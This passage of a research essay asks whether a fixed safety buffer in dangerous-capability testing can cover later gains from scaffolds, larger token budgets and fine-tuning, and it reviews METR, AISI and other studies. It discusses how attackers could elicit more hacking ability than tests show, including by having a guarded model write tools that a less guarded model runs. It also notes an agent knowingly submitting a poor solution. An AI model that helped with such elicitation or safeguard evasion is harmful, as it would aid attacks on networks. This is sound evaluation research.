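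*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a larger model can replace a scaffold by training models to imitate a scaffolded system without using the scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the system they imitated, while larger ones could narrow or close the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason why some scaffolds are hard to replace. Under a standard but unproved assumption in computer science, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that a model cannot solve with only a little reasoning. The gain from such a scaffold depends on how long the model may reason without it, which the compute-equivalent gain leaves out.

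Scaffolding gains from 2020 to 2023 may also be a poor guide to what scaffolds add now. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that extra hand-built structure, such as search trees or separate planners and workers, often failed to help capable agents and sometimes hurt them. Its hypothesis is that developers now train models in a loop of planning, acting and fixing errors, so the models have learned what CodeT, Reflexion and LATS used to supply. This would slow the rate for the strongest models, but it is less reassuring for our developer, because a weaker model with little such training would still have much to gain from a scaffold.

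Some researchers no longer convert scaffolding gains into training compute. Lifland and colleagues had themselves suggested that future work track performance directly, especially over long periods. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents on a task. Its example was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated their horizon at between $0 and $3,000. A scaffold that raised scores only by spending heavily would barely raise this horizon, which answers the objection about running costs. The measure is less informative about an attacker who can't hire skilled people at any price and would willingly pay more for agents than the human labour would cost.

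Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also used accuracy and cost, taken from a public leaderboard of agents. They found that in some cases the choice of scaffold matters nearly as much as the choice of model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reported gaps of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds on the same model. A developer can compare such figures with a pass mark without guessing how much extra training would produce the same gain.

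## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model fixed

The most direct way to learn what a scaffold adds is to run one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and compare the scores. Most experiments compare scaffolds from about the same time, so they mainly reveal elicitation gaps. They are only indirect evidence about the buffer, which has to cover scaffolds built later.

### GPT-4 in METR's scaffolds

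METR ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2024 to give a rough idea of the size of the allowance, which its example protocol had not specified. It collected 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing servers, building small web services and answering hard science questions using a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had stopped rising by that limit.

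METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 with its simplest scaffold, which had only a command line and Python. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then kept the June version and added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. With these additions, the score rose to 38%.

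That last gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of ±6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Sixteen points is about 11 of our developer's 70 hacking tasks, which a buffer of 12 would just cover. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's ability dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

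METR gave two reasons to think its estimates were too high. It included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at some of the tasks, which may exaggerate the differences between agents near that agent's level. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model's 5% score was probably too low.

Other reasons pointed the opposite way. Few of the tasks resembled dangerous work, and the two hacking tasks accounted for 2% of the total weight. OpenAI had probably tuned GPT-4 less for dangerous work, which would leave more easy gains for others. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, and it had not tried several obvious techniques. These reasons matter more for a buffer, because an attacker can try whatever METR left out. But a new scaffold does not always improve performance. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a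 version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

### Claude Code and Codex against plain scaffolds

AI companies have since put far more work into scaffolds than METR did. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay critical of METR's time horizons, argues that much of the change in what AI could do in practice between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rather than from better models. If so, METR would have missed a large gain from scaffolds over those eight months because it tested models in its own.

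A comment on the essay pointed out that METR had tested both products. In its most detailed comparison, from February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 on its time-horizon tasks in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own design. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies compare the proposals and choose the best one to carry out.

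METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the horizons each time to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably slightly worse, though neither difference was significant. METR also checked for faults that might have lowered the products' scores by reading transcripts of tasks on which they did unusually badly, and it re-marked some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces. Its earlier trials with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

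Quadrupling the token limit barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code. METR first allowed 8 million tokens per task, and the model's score was still rising near that limit, so Claude Code might have needed more tokens than a plain loop. METR then repeated the measurement with 32 million.

The comparison is also limited because METR ran Codex with the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may use that scaffold much better. The METR researcher who did the work doubted that switching models would more than double the horizon. That is a loose bound for setting a buffer, since one doubling is nearly half of the 2.2 doublings of room in our worked example. The researcher also thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might make both products moderately better.

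Both products are also designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, noticed that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. This design may explain why programmers notice a gain that METR did not find. A product can help a person steer a model without increasing the length of the tasks that the model can finish alone. An attacker who guides the model would get the same help, so METR's result is better evidence about attacks by an agent alone than about attacks that a person guides.

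### Running the same test twice

A difference in score between two scaffolds is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compared the differences between scaffolds with the variation between repeat runs. It tested seven models in Claude Code, in OpenCode (an open-source product with similar tools) and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, and the paper separated the 45 hardest, which take a person more than an hour, from the other 447. The table gives the share of those 447 tasks that each of four models solved, using the first run where there were several.

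| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5% | 79.3% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9% | 93.4% |

Eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds were, with 90% confidence, no larger than 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run in the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 in every scaffold. Five points on our developer's test would be three or four tasks, well inside a buffer of 12.

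Some pairings of scaffold and model did show a real effect. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. In 34 runs the agent stopped there, and 33 of them failed. METR would call this a spurious failure. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A developer therefore can't measure a scaffold's gain on one model and assume it applies to another.

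The repeat runs also show that small tests often miss real differences. Liu and Han calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Our developer's 70 tasks are much closer to the first case, so a new scaffold could use up most of a 12-task buffer without producing a statistically significant change.

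Liu and Han had to discard their first results for a different reason. When DeepSeek and Qwen agents had web access, they fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the attempts that fetched the fix and received a score, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. A tester comparing an old scaffold with a new one that includes web search could mistake the higher pass rate for a gain in ability.

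Scaffolds with the same average score can also solve different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, but that the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five agents that all used GPT-4o on 300 programming issues. All five solved only 52 of the issues, and the best one missed 37 that at least one other solved. At that rate, an attacker who tried all five scaffolds on our developer's 70 tasks would solve about nine more than with the best single one. Some of that gain would come from chance, since Liu and Han's repeat runs also solved different tasks each time, so five attempts in one scaffold would bring part of it too.

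### The same model in successive versions of a scaffold

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring the quantity needed to set a buffer. They ran one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold that Alibaba designed for its Qwen models. The releases span roughly half a year. The model attempted the same 50 SWE-Bench Verified tasks twice in each release, for a total of 3,500 runs.

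The model solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, and its score varied between 23% and 39% across releases with no significant trend. The best score came from one of the earliest releases. Token use per task rose from an average of about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, because the instructions had grown and the agent took more turns. In one update, token use more than doubled and the score rose from 26% to 33%, while in another, token use rose by half and the score stayed at 26%.

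This evidence is somewhat reassuring for a buffer. The model failed most of the tasks, so a better scaffold had plenty of room to help. But 45 of the 50 tasks take a person less than an hour, and a scaffold's planning and note-keeping should matter most on longer work. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also stopped every run after ten minutes, which may have penalised the later, slower releases. They followed only one product, whereas an attacker can choose the best of many.

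Liu and Han ran a similar test over a longer period, with a stronger model. They ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from September 2025 and in one about a year newer. It solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks in the old release and 35 or 36 in each of three runs of the new one. The old release cost less than half as much per task. This is weaker evidence about buffers because the test put a recent model in an old scaffold, while a buffer concerns old models in recent scaffolds, which may have more to gain.

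*DCAS* (2026) tested a model that researchers had fine-tuned to make its own plans while working in one release of Claude Code. The fine-tuned model scored 55.8% in that release and 57.2% in a later one, a gain of 1.4 points. The fine-tuning and the plans together had added 13 points over the original model. A customer who can fine-tune a model may therefore use up much more of the buffer than one who only updates the scaffold.

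None of these experiments tested a model on dangerous tasks with a planned series of better scaffolds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes such a series for ordinary coding work, but nobody has run it yet. The model would attempt a fixed set of tasks with no tools, then with the ability to run tests, then with search as well, and finally with the ability to write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. The last step matters most for a buffer, because an agent that keeps its tools could go on improving after release without anyone publishing a new scaffold.

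### Cases in which the scaffold mattered a great deal

Not all of METR's results have been reassuring. When it tested OpenAI's o1 models, a small amount of work on the scaffold raised their performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended, and METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. METR developed Triframe for one of these early reasoning models. Scaffolds that suited GPT-4 did not suit the new kind of model, and testers needed time to discover this. A claim that a model can't do something, when based on a few days of testing, is therefore least secure for the first model of a new type.

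A poor choice of scaffold can hide most of a model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from HAL, a project that runs many models in several scaffolds. GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for programming, and 12% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and 34% respectively, and the gap for the smaller o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Both scaffolds were available at the time, so these are elicitation gaps. Developers do better to test in several scaffolds than to rely on a buffer for such gaps, because no sensible buffer would cover a fourfold difference in score.

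The 28-point gap in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* came from Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of questions. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most on these questions, contrary to the study's preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The best scaffolds for Opus made it plan before acting, either in a separate first phase or through a small team with a planner, an actor and a rater.

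The 28-point gap should be discounted for good reasons. The study switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a scaffold that forces a model to plan may only have restored what the model would normally do. The plain loop also had different web tools from the other scaffolds. A software fault interrupted many of the Anthropic runs, and when the study counted those runs as failures, the gap for Opus fell to 14 points. METR's preliminary measurements showed the opposite pattern for Opus 4.5, which did better in plain ReAct than in Triframe, though GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

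These two studies are also the main evidence here on teams of agents. Both used small teams, so they don't show whether large teams bring the increasing returns that Goemans and colleagues expect when the underlying model is very capable.

Late in 2025, the outside firm Poetiq produced a clearer gain on a released model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out late that same year. Poetiq built a system around the model that proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it against the puzzle's worked examples and revises it. ARC Prize (2025) verified the system on ARC-AGI-2, its set of abstract puzzles. The system raised the score from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.

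Gains on newer models look smaller in percentage points but may not be smaller in effect. In February, Imbue (2026), another company, used an evolutionary search to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.1% to 95.1%, at $8.71 per puzzle. Imbue attributed the modest gain to the lack of room near the top of the scale. However, Imbue eliminated 59% of the model's failures, while Poetiq eliminated a third. A buffer set in percentage points would therefore understate the newer result.

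ARC Prize notes that such systems are so far specific to one domain and need some way to check answers. Puzzles provide that check, and so does hacking, where an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with no outside help and eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. Performance on a set of exercises from a high-school hacking competition rose by more than 40%. The same proportional gain would take our developer's model from 22 tasks to about 31, using up nine of the 12 tasks in the buffer. The exercises were easy and the model weak by current standards. The study also allowed changes to the model as well as the scaffold, and customers who reach a model through an interface often can't change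 the model.

### Token budgets and agents that stop early

A customer can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer, without any new scaffold. METR researchers argue in joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that many tests never show a model's ability because the agent does too little work. On PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model, but Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, though this may partly be because agents keep going when the work is going well. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on jobs that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour.

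METR's staff once expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, to level off as they gave agents more attempts, but scores kept rising. The score from a single long attempt does level off. But the agent can see its score as it works, so a scaffold that starts many attempts and keeps the best one would get the whole gain from the extra attempts. Such a scaffold is simple to write, so it is worth including in tests.

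The UK's AISI has measured the effect of budgets most systematically. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens per hacking task and a tool that shortens the record of earlier steps so that the agent can keep going. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields, and its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reported a separate study by Lyptus Research. The table compares the figures from these studies with METR's check on Claude Code.

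| Source | Work and model | Tokens per task | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | short hacking tasks, strongest models | 2.5 million to 50 million | horizon at 80% success up from about 2 hours to 14 (2.8 doublings) |
| AISI | short hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | horizon at 80% success up from about 40 minutes to 4 hours (2.6 doublings) |
| The Decoder | hacking tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million to 10 million | horizon up from 3.1 hours to 10.5 (1.8 doublings) |
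| AISI | attacks on simulated networks | 10 million to 100 million | gains of up to 59%, with no levelling off |
| AISI | software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | performance up by about 25% |
| METR | software tasks, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 8 million to 32 million | horizon barely changed |
| AISI | HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark | beyond the usual budget | none |

The two results on software are compatible, since METR started from a budget close to the one at which AISI stopped. The hacking results are more serious for our developer, whose tests allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its room was 2.2 doublings, and the first two rows exceed that without any change in the model or any cleverness by the attacker. AISI found that older models gain less from extra tokens, so a weak model might improve less than this, but a developer can't assume so without running the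 test.

A small token budget lowers agents' results most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow nearly in proportion to the time a person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, on less than 30 million tokens. A developer that sets its danger threshold at an eight-hour horizon and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens has therefore largely ruled out finding that a model reaches the threshold.

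Fixing this would cost the developer little. An average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so five attempts at each of our developer's 70 tasks would cost around $3,500, though the longest simulated attacks cost more. The developer can therefore treat most of the effect of budgets as an elicitation gap and close it before release.

Part of the effect still belongs in the buffer, because tokens get cheaper while the model is on the market. In AISI's figures for the strongest models, each doubling of tokens added about two-thirds of a doubling to the horizon. If that rate held at larger budgets, an attacker with a fixed budget would gain two-thirds of a doubling each time the token price halved. A little over three halvings would use up the 2.2 doublings of room, even without a better scaffold.

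### What seems to drive the differences

The amount of tuning the developer has already done explains many of the results. Training GPT-4 to follow instructions and act as an agent added three times as many points as METR's scaffolds did afterwards. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a more direct test, in which researchers trained one Qwen model further while it worked inside different scaffolds. The training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made for Qwen models, and 22.6 points in Codex, plausibly because Alibaba had already made the easy improvements in its own scaffold. When a developer tunes its model heavily before testing, customers can gain less from scaffolding afterwards, but only on tasks similar to those it tuned for. Most companies have commercial reasons to tune for programming and few to tune for breaking into networks, so the small gains on programming benchmarks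 may understate the gains still available in hacking.

The gap between scaffolds also varies with model generation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of programming issues in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. For recent Claude and Gemini models, the companies' own scaffolds lead the best open-source ones by only 2 to 4 points. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffold raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold, and new models in basic scaffolds did not catch up with the previous generation's best agent. By AISI's latest tests, the gap had begun to close. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had stopped helping, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had yet to catch up with new models.

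Small models still depend heavily on the scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six scaffolds in which one lightweight coding model's score varied by up to 44 points. Extra tokens, however, help newer models more than older ones. A developer with a weak model should therefore worry more about better tools and instructions, while a developer with a strong model should worry more about long runs. A safety buffer measured on a weak model would be the wrong size for a strong one, and vice versa.

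The gain from a fuller scaffold can shrink or grow as models improve, depending on the kind of work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* also cites a study of ten models in which the gain shrank as models got better at repairing reported bugs, but grew with ability on open-ended work in a code repository. In investment banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that three scaffolds made only a modest difference to the quality of work by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but a large difference to how long it took. According to AISI, extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code, mathematics and exploits. A 32-step attack on a network is both long and easy to check, and it is more like open-ended work than bug repair. Nearly all the experiments that found small effects from scaffolds used bug repair or other well-specified software tasks.

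## Whether a fixed buffer can be justified

The experiments suggest that new scaffolds add little on bug repair, and they leave the gains on network attacks almost unmeasured. Our developer still has to choose a buffer. Its simplest option is to pick one number before testing and use it for every model, as Anthropic did with its factor of six. Four premises would justify such a number:

1. Within a set period, better scaffolds can improve this model by at most some amount, g.
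2. The developer can estimate g from the gains that scaffolds brought in the past.
3. Gains come smoothly, measured on the same scale as the capability threshold.
4. The period ends, because the developer tests the model again or withdraws it.

If all four are true, a buffer of at least g keeps the inability claim true for the whole period.

### The case for one number

A developer that fixes its buffer in advance can't shrink it after seeing a score it dislikes. Commercial pressure is hardest to resist when staff must decide, shortly before a launch, whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger. With a fixed buffer, they only have to do a subtraction, which an auditor can repeat.

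The number doesn't have to be accurate either, because a developer that is unsure of g can round up. If the number is too large, the developer runs some investigations it didn't need, whereas if it is too small, the developer sells a dangerous model under a false claim.

The strongest support for a fixed buffer is evidence that developers' own training already captures most of what scaffolds offer. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compared a plain coding agent, which had a command line, file tools and little else, with four elaborate open-source systems for machine-learning competitions. Each comparison used the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit. Across 17 pairings of system and model, none of the elaborate systems clearly beat the plain agent. One did better on average with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In a further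 test on 14 tasks, the plain agent reached medal standard in 55.7% of runs, compared with 45.2% when it could delegate work to helpers and 33.3% when three agents worked in parallel and sent each other messages.

The difference in performance between scaffolds has also narrowed on programming tasks. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of issues depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. If this pattern held everywhere, a modest buffer would cover any gains outsiders could get from better scaffolding on a well-tuned model.

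### The limit on what scaffolds can add

Scaffolding can probably improve any given model only up to a limit, since a scaffold can only use what the model can do. Extra computation also stops helping at some point. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to make good use of most of it. But researchers keep finding ways to raise these plateaus, and a developer can know that a limit exists without knowing where it is.

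The limit also depends on who builds the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks were questions about what the characters in a story know, believe and want. Each strong model could practise on 195 questions with answers, and the researchers then tested its finished scaffold on 3,900 hidden questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Every strong model's scaffold improved the score, and models that reasoned for longer wrote better scaffolds. The other target model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was stronger than GPT-5.4-mini and gained less.

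Much of the improvement came from moving work out of the model. The scaffolds sorted questions by type, used ordinary code for the error-prone steps and enforced the answer format. On one of the four question sets, the best scaffolds reduced the problems to rules that code could apply. A developer whose model scored 0.49 in March would have been wrong to assume that better scaffolds could add only a few points, because the highest score the model could reach depended partly on models that other companies had not yet released.

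A defender of the fixed buffer can reply that anyone with access to a stronger model would use it for the attack, which is true if that model will cooperate. But its developer may have trained it to refuse hacking requests and may watch for misuse, while a request for a general note-taking and planning tool looks harmless. An attacker could have the stronger model write the tool and then run it with an older, less guarded model. The defender's reply is stronger where an attacker has no practice questions with known answers, since Qian and colleagues' builders relied on them. However, hackers often have them, because they can rehearse on copies of the target's software.

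### Past gains as a guide to future ones

Past gains come mostly from programming, and gains in one kind of work are a poor predictor of gains in another. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, one small change to an agent's instructions raised average scores in all four configurations tested on the ARC-AGI-3 games and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test, but had small and mixed effects on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

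The effect of the scaffold also varies with task difficulty. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, excluding runs interrupted by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Opus 4.7 was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. A developer that measured g on the easier questions would have underestimated it about ninefold for the harder ones. The same paper cites a study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which predictions of agents' scores got worse when the scaffold changed, although the agents' ranking stayed stable. The stable ranking doesn't help set a buffer, because a buffer depends on the scores themselves.

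Better models may also gain more from complicated scaffolds, as Goemans and colleagues expect. If so, a developer that measured g on last year's models would set too small a buffer for this year's. In the machine-learning competitions, however, teams of agents did no better than one agent, even with strong models. But those competitions reward steady improvement of one piece of work, and an attack on a company network may be easier to divide among several agents.

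The obvious fix is to set the buffer at the largest gain seen in any similar kind of work. For hacking, that would include AISI's gain from larger token budgets, most of which the developer can capture in its own tests before release. The buffer would still need a figure for gains made after release, which have the least data. Goemans and colleagues think gains from extra computation are the easiest to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular scaling laws for them. Gains from tools and scaffolds are harder to extrapolate.

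### The dispute over unused ability

AI researchers disagree about the size of the *overhang*, the ability in today's models that nobody has yet drawn out. A large overhang would make any modest g unsafe.

People who expect large improvements after release point out that companies put far more effort into the next model than into studying the last one. They also argue that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities people later found in it, and that people will presumably know much more about today's models in three years. A sceptic's failure to think of an untried method is weak evidence that none exists.

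The sceptics answer that developers now train their models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which brings out most of the ability that is easy to reach. Many of the failures they see in daily use look like failures to understand, which no scaffold would fix. They also propose bounding the gain by assuming that, with enough effort, a model could do as well on neglected tasks as it already does on the tasks its developer trained it for. If our developer's model had a horizon of four hours on programming and 1.7 hours on hacking, the bound for hacking would be about 1.2 doublings, well within the developer's margin.

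The two sides could settle part of the dispute by checking whether the best models of 18 months ago, in today's best scaffolds, match today's models. In programming, they seem not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6% in the best scaffold listed in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, while Opus 4 scored 73.2% in an ordinary one. This supports the sceptics on the work that companies care about most, but it is weaker evidence about break-ins, which companies have had less commercial reason to train for.

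Even a sceptical estimate is a problem for our developer. One sceptical researcher allows that very heavy spending on computation might move a model forward by 6 to 12 months of ordinary progress. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, 6 to 12 months is 1.5 to 3 doublings, and our developer's 2.2 doublings fall in the middle of that range.

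### Gains that arrive all at once

A single missing tool can hold back a whole task. The largest effect in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* came from letting the model work directly in the environment where its code ran. The model could then look at the data, run its code and fix mistakes as it went, and strong models scored much higher. Before, it had to write a complete program without looking at the data, and saw only the error message if the program crashed. None of the later additions brought a significant gain. *Harness Engineering* similarly supposes a floor below which an agent can't work at all because it lacks a loop, a tool or a memory.

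Long attacks make such jumps more likely. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and one failed step ends the attack, it finishes about 3% of the time. A scaffold that checks each step and raises the chance to 98% would let it finish about 52% of the time. A gradual improvement on single steps can therefore appear as a sudden rise in completed attacks. A developer that sets its threshold on completed attacks should also record how far each attempt got, because the improvement will show there first.

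The best-known sudden change came in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning effective. Ord's rule of thumb is that running a model with ten times as much computation has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in training compute. By this rule, someone could use up a sixfold buffer with about 13 times as much computation. The twentyfold rise in tokens that AISI tested would be equivalent to about eight times the training compute. Ord reports that OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini.

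Extra computation had not helped earlier models much. Developers made it effective through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and sold the results as new models, so this example does not show an unchanged model improving after release. Someone with an older model's weights could train it in a similar way, but a customer using GPT-4 through an interface could not.

A fixed buffer can absorb a jump smaller than the buffer. Testers can also prevent many jumps by giving the model every obvious tool before release, so that the measured score includes those gains. Neither remedy covers a tool that nobody has thought of, and two years of gradual scaffold improvements give a developer little evidence about how large a jump such a tool would cause.

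### Test suites without hard enough tasks

A test can measure a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR places a model's ability between easy tasks that it can do and hard ones that it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged time-horizon suite as "now nearly saturated". *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated that there were perhaps a dozen tasks that the best models could not reliably do.

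When a result depends on so few tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

Harder tasks are slow and expensive to make. The essay estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. It predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same problem with hacking tests.

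METR's November suite again includes some tasks that the best models fail. According to Newsroom America, some of these tasks call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. In the title of their update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so a model's weakness at open-ended judgment gives a developer little reassurance about hacking.

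An exhausted suite can set a minimum size for a fixed buffer. Suppose a suite can't measure horizons above 16 hours, and a developer sets its danger threshold at 40 hours. Models with true horizons of 20 and 39 hours would both score "at least 16", and nobody could tell that the second was almost at the threshold. The developer can solve this by setting its alert threshold at or below 16 hours, so that any model that exhausts the suite triggers action. The buffer is then at least 1.3 doublings, even if scaffolds add very little. Our developer has an easier job, because METR's suite can measure its eight-hour threshold.

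### Claims without an end date

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the buffer has to last indefinitely, and steady scaffolding gains would eventually exhaust any fixed buffer. At one doubling a year, they would use up a buffer of 2.2 doublings in a little over two years.

A defender of a fixed buffer can reply that gains on one model should shrink over time. If scaffolds added one doubling in the first year, then half as much each year as the year before, the total would never exceed two doublings, and a buffer of 2.2 doublings would always be enough. But if the first year brought 1.2 doublings, the total would approach 2.4 and eventually exceed the buffer. Whether the buffer is permanently sufficient would therefore depend on a difference that no experiment so far could detect. The calculation also leaves out falling token prices and new training methods that people with the weights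 can apply.

Another reply is that an old open model stops mattering once better ones are available. Ord adds that an open model which needs huge amounts of computation for every user is less useful to criminals than an equally capable model that does not. Both points may be right, but they change the developer's claim from its model lacking the ability to its model adding little danger to a world that already has the ability. To show that, the developer needs evidence about other people's models.

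### Two models with the same score

Suppose our developer tests two models on the 70 hacking tasks and each solves 22. The threshold is 40 and the buffer is 12, so both pass. The developer then reads the records of each model's 48 failures.

Model A usually found the weak point, but then lost its notes, misread a long output or ran out of time waiting for a command. These execution errors caused 30 of its 48 failures. Model B handled its tools well but mostly did not recognise the flaw, and execution errors caused only 6 of its failures. If a new scaffold fixes two-thirds of the failures caused by execution errors, model A solves 42 tasks and crosses the threshold, while model B solves 26. No single buffer suits both models. A buffer of 12 tasks is too small for A, and one large enough for A would make the developer stop and investigate B unnecessarily.

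Real tests support the distinction. *ReCreate* compared five GPT-4o agents, and the four weaker scaffolds each missed between 65 and 82 programming issues that another scaffold solved. Many failures that looked like limits of the model were therefore limits of one scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that choosing the right scaffold for each task could have produced a perfect score on CORE-Bench with either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Nobody knows the right scaffold in advance, but an attacker who can check each result can try every scaffold in turn.

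Model B isn't entirely safe. If the knowledge it lacks is public, a scaffold with a search tool or a library of known flaws could supply it. Knowledge that experts hold only in their heads, or that governments keep secret, is harder to add. The developer should therefore consider how easily an outsider could fix each failure, regardless of whether it looks like clumsiness or ignorance.

### One model, two attackers

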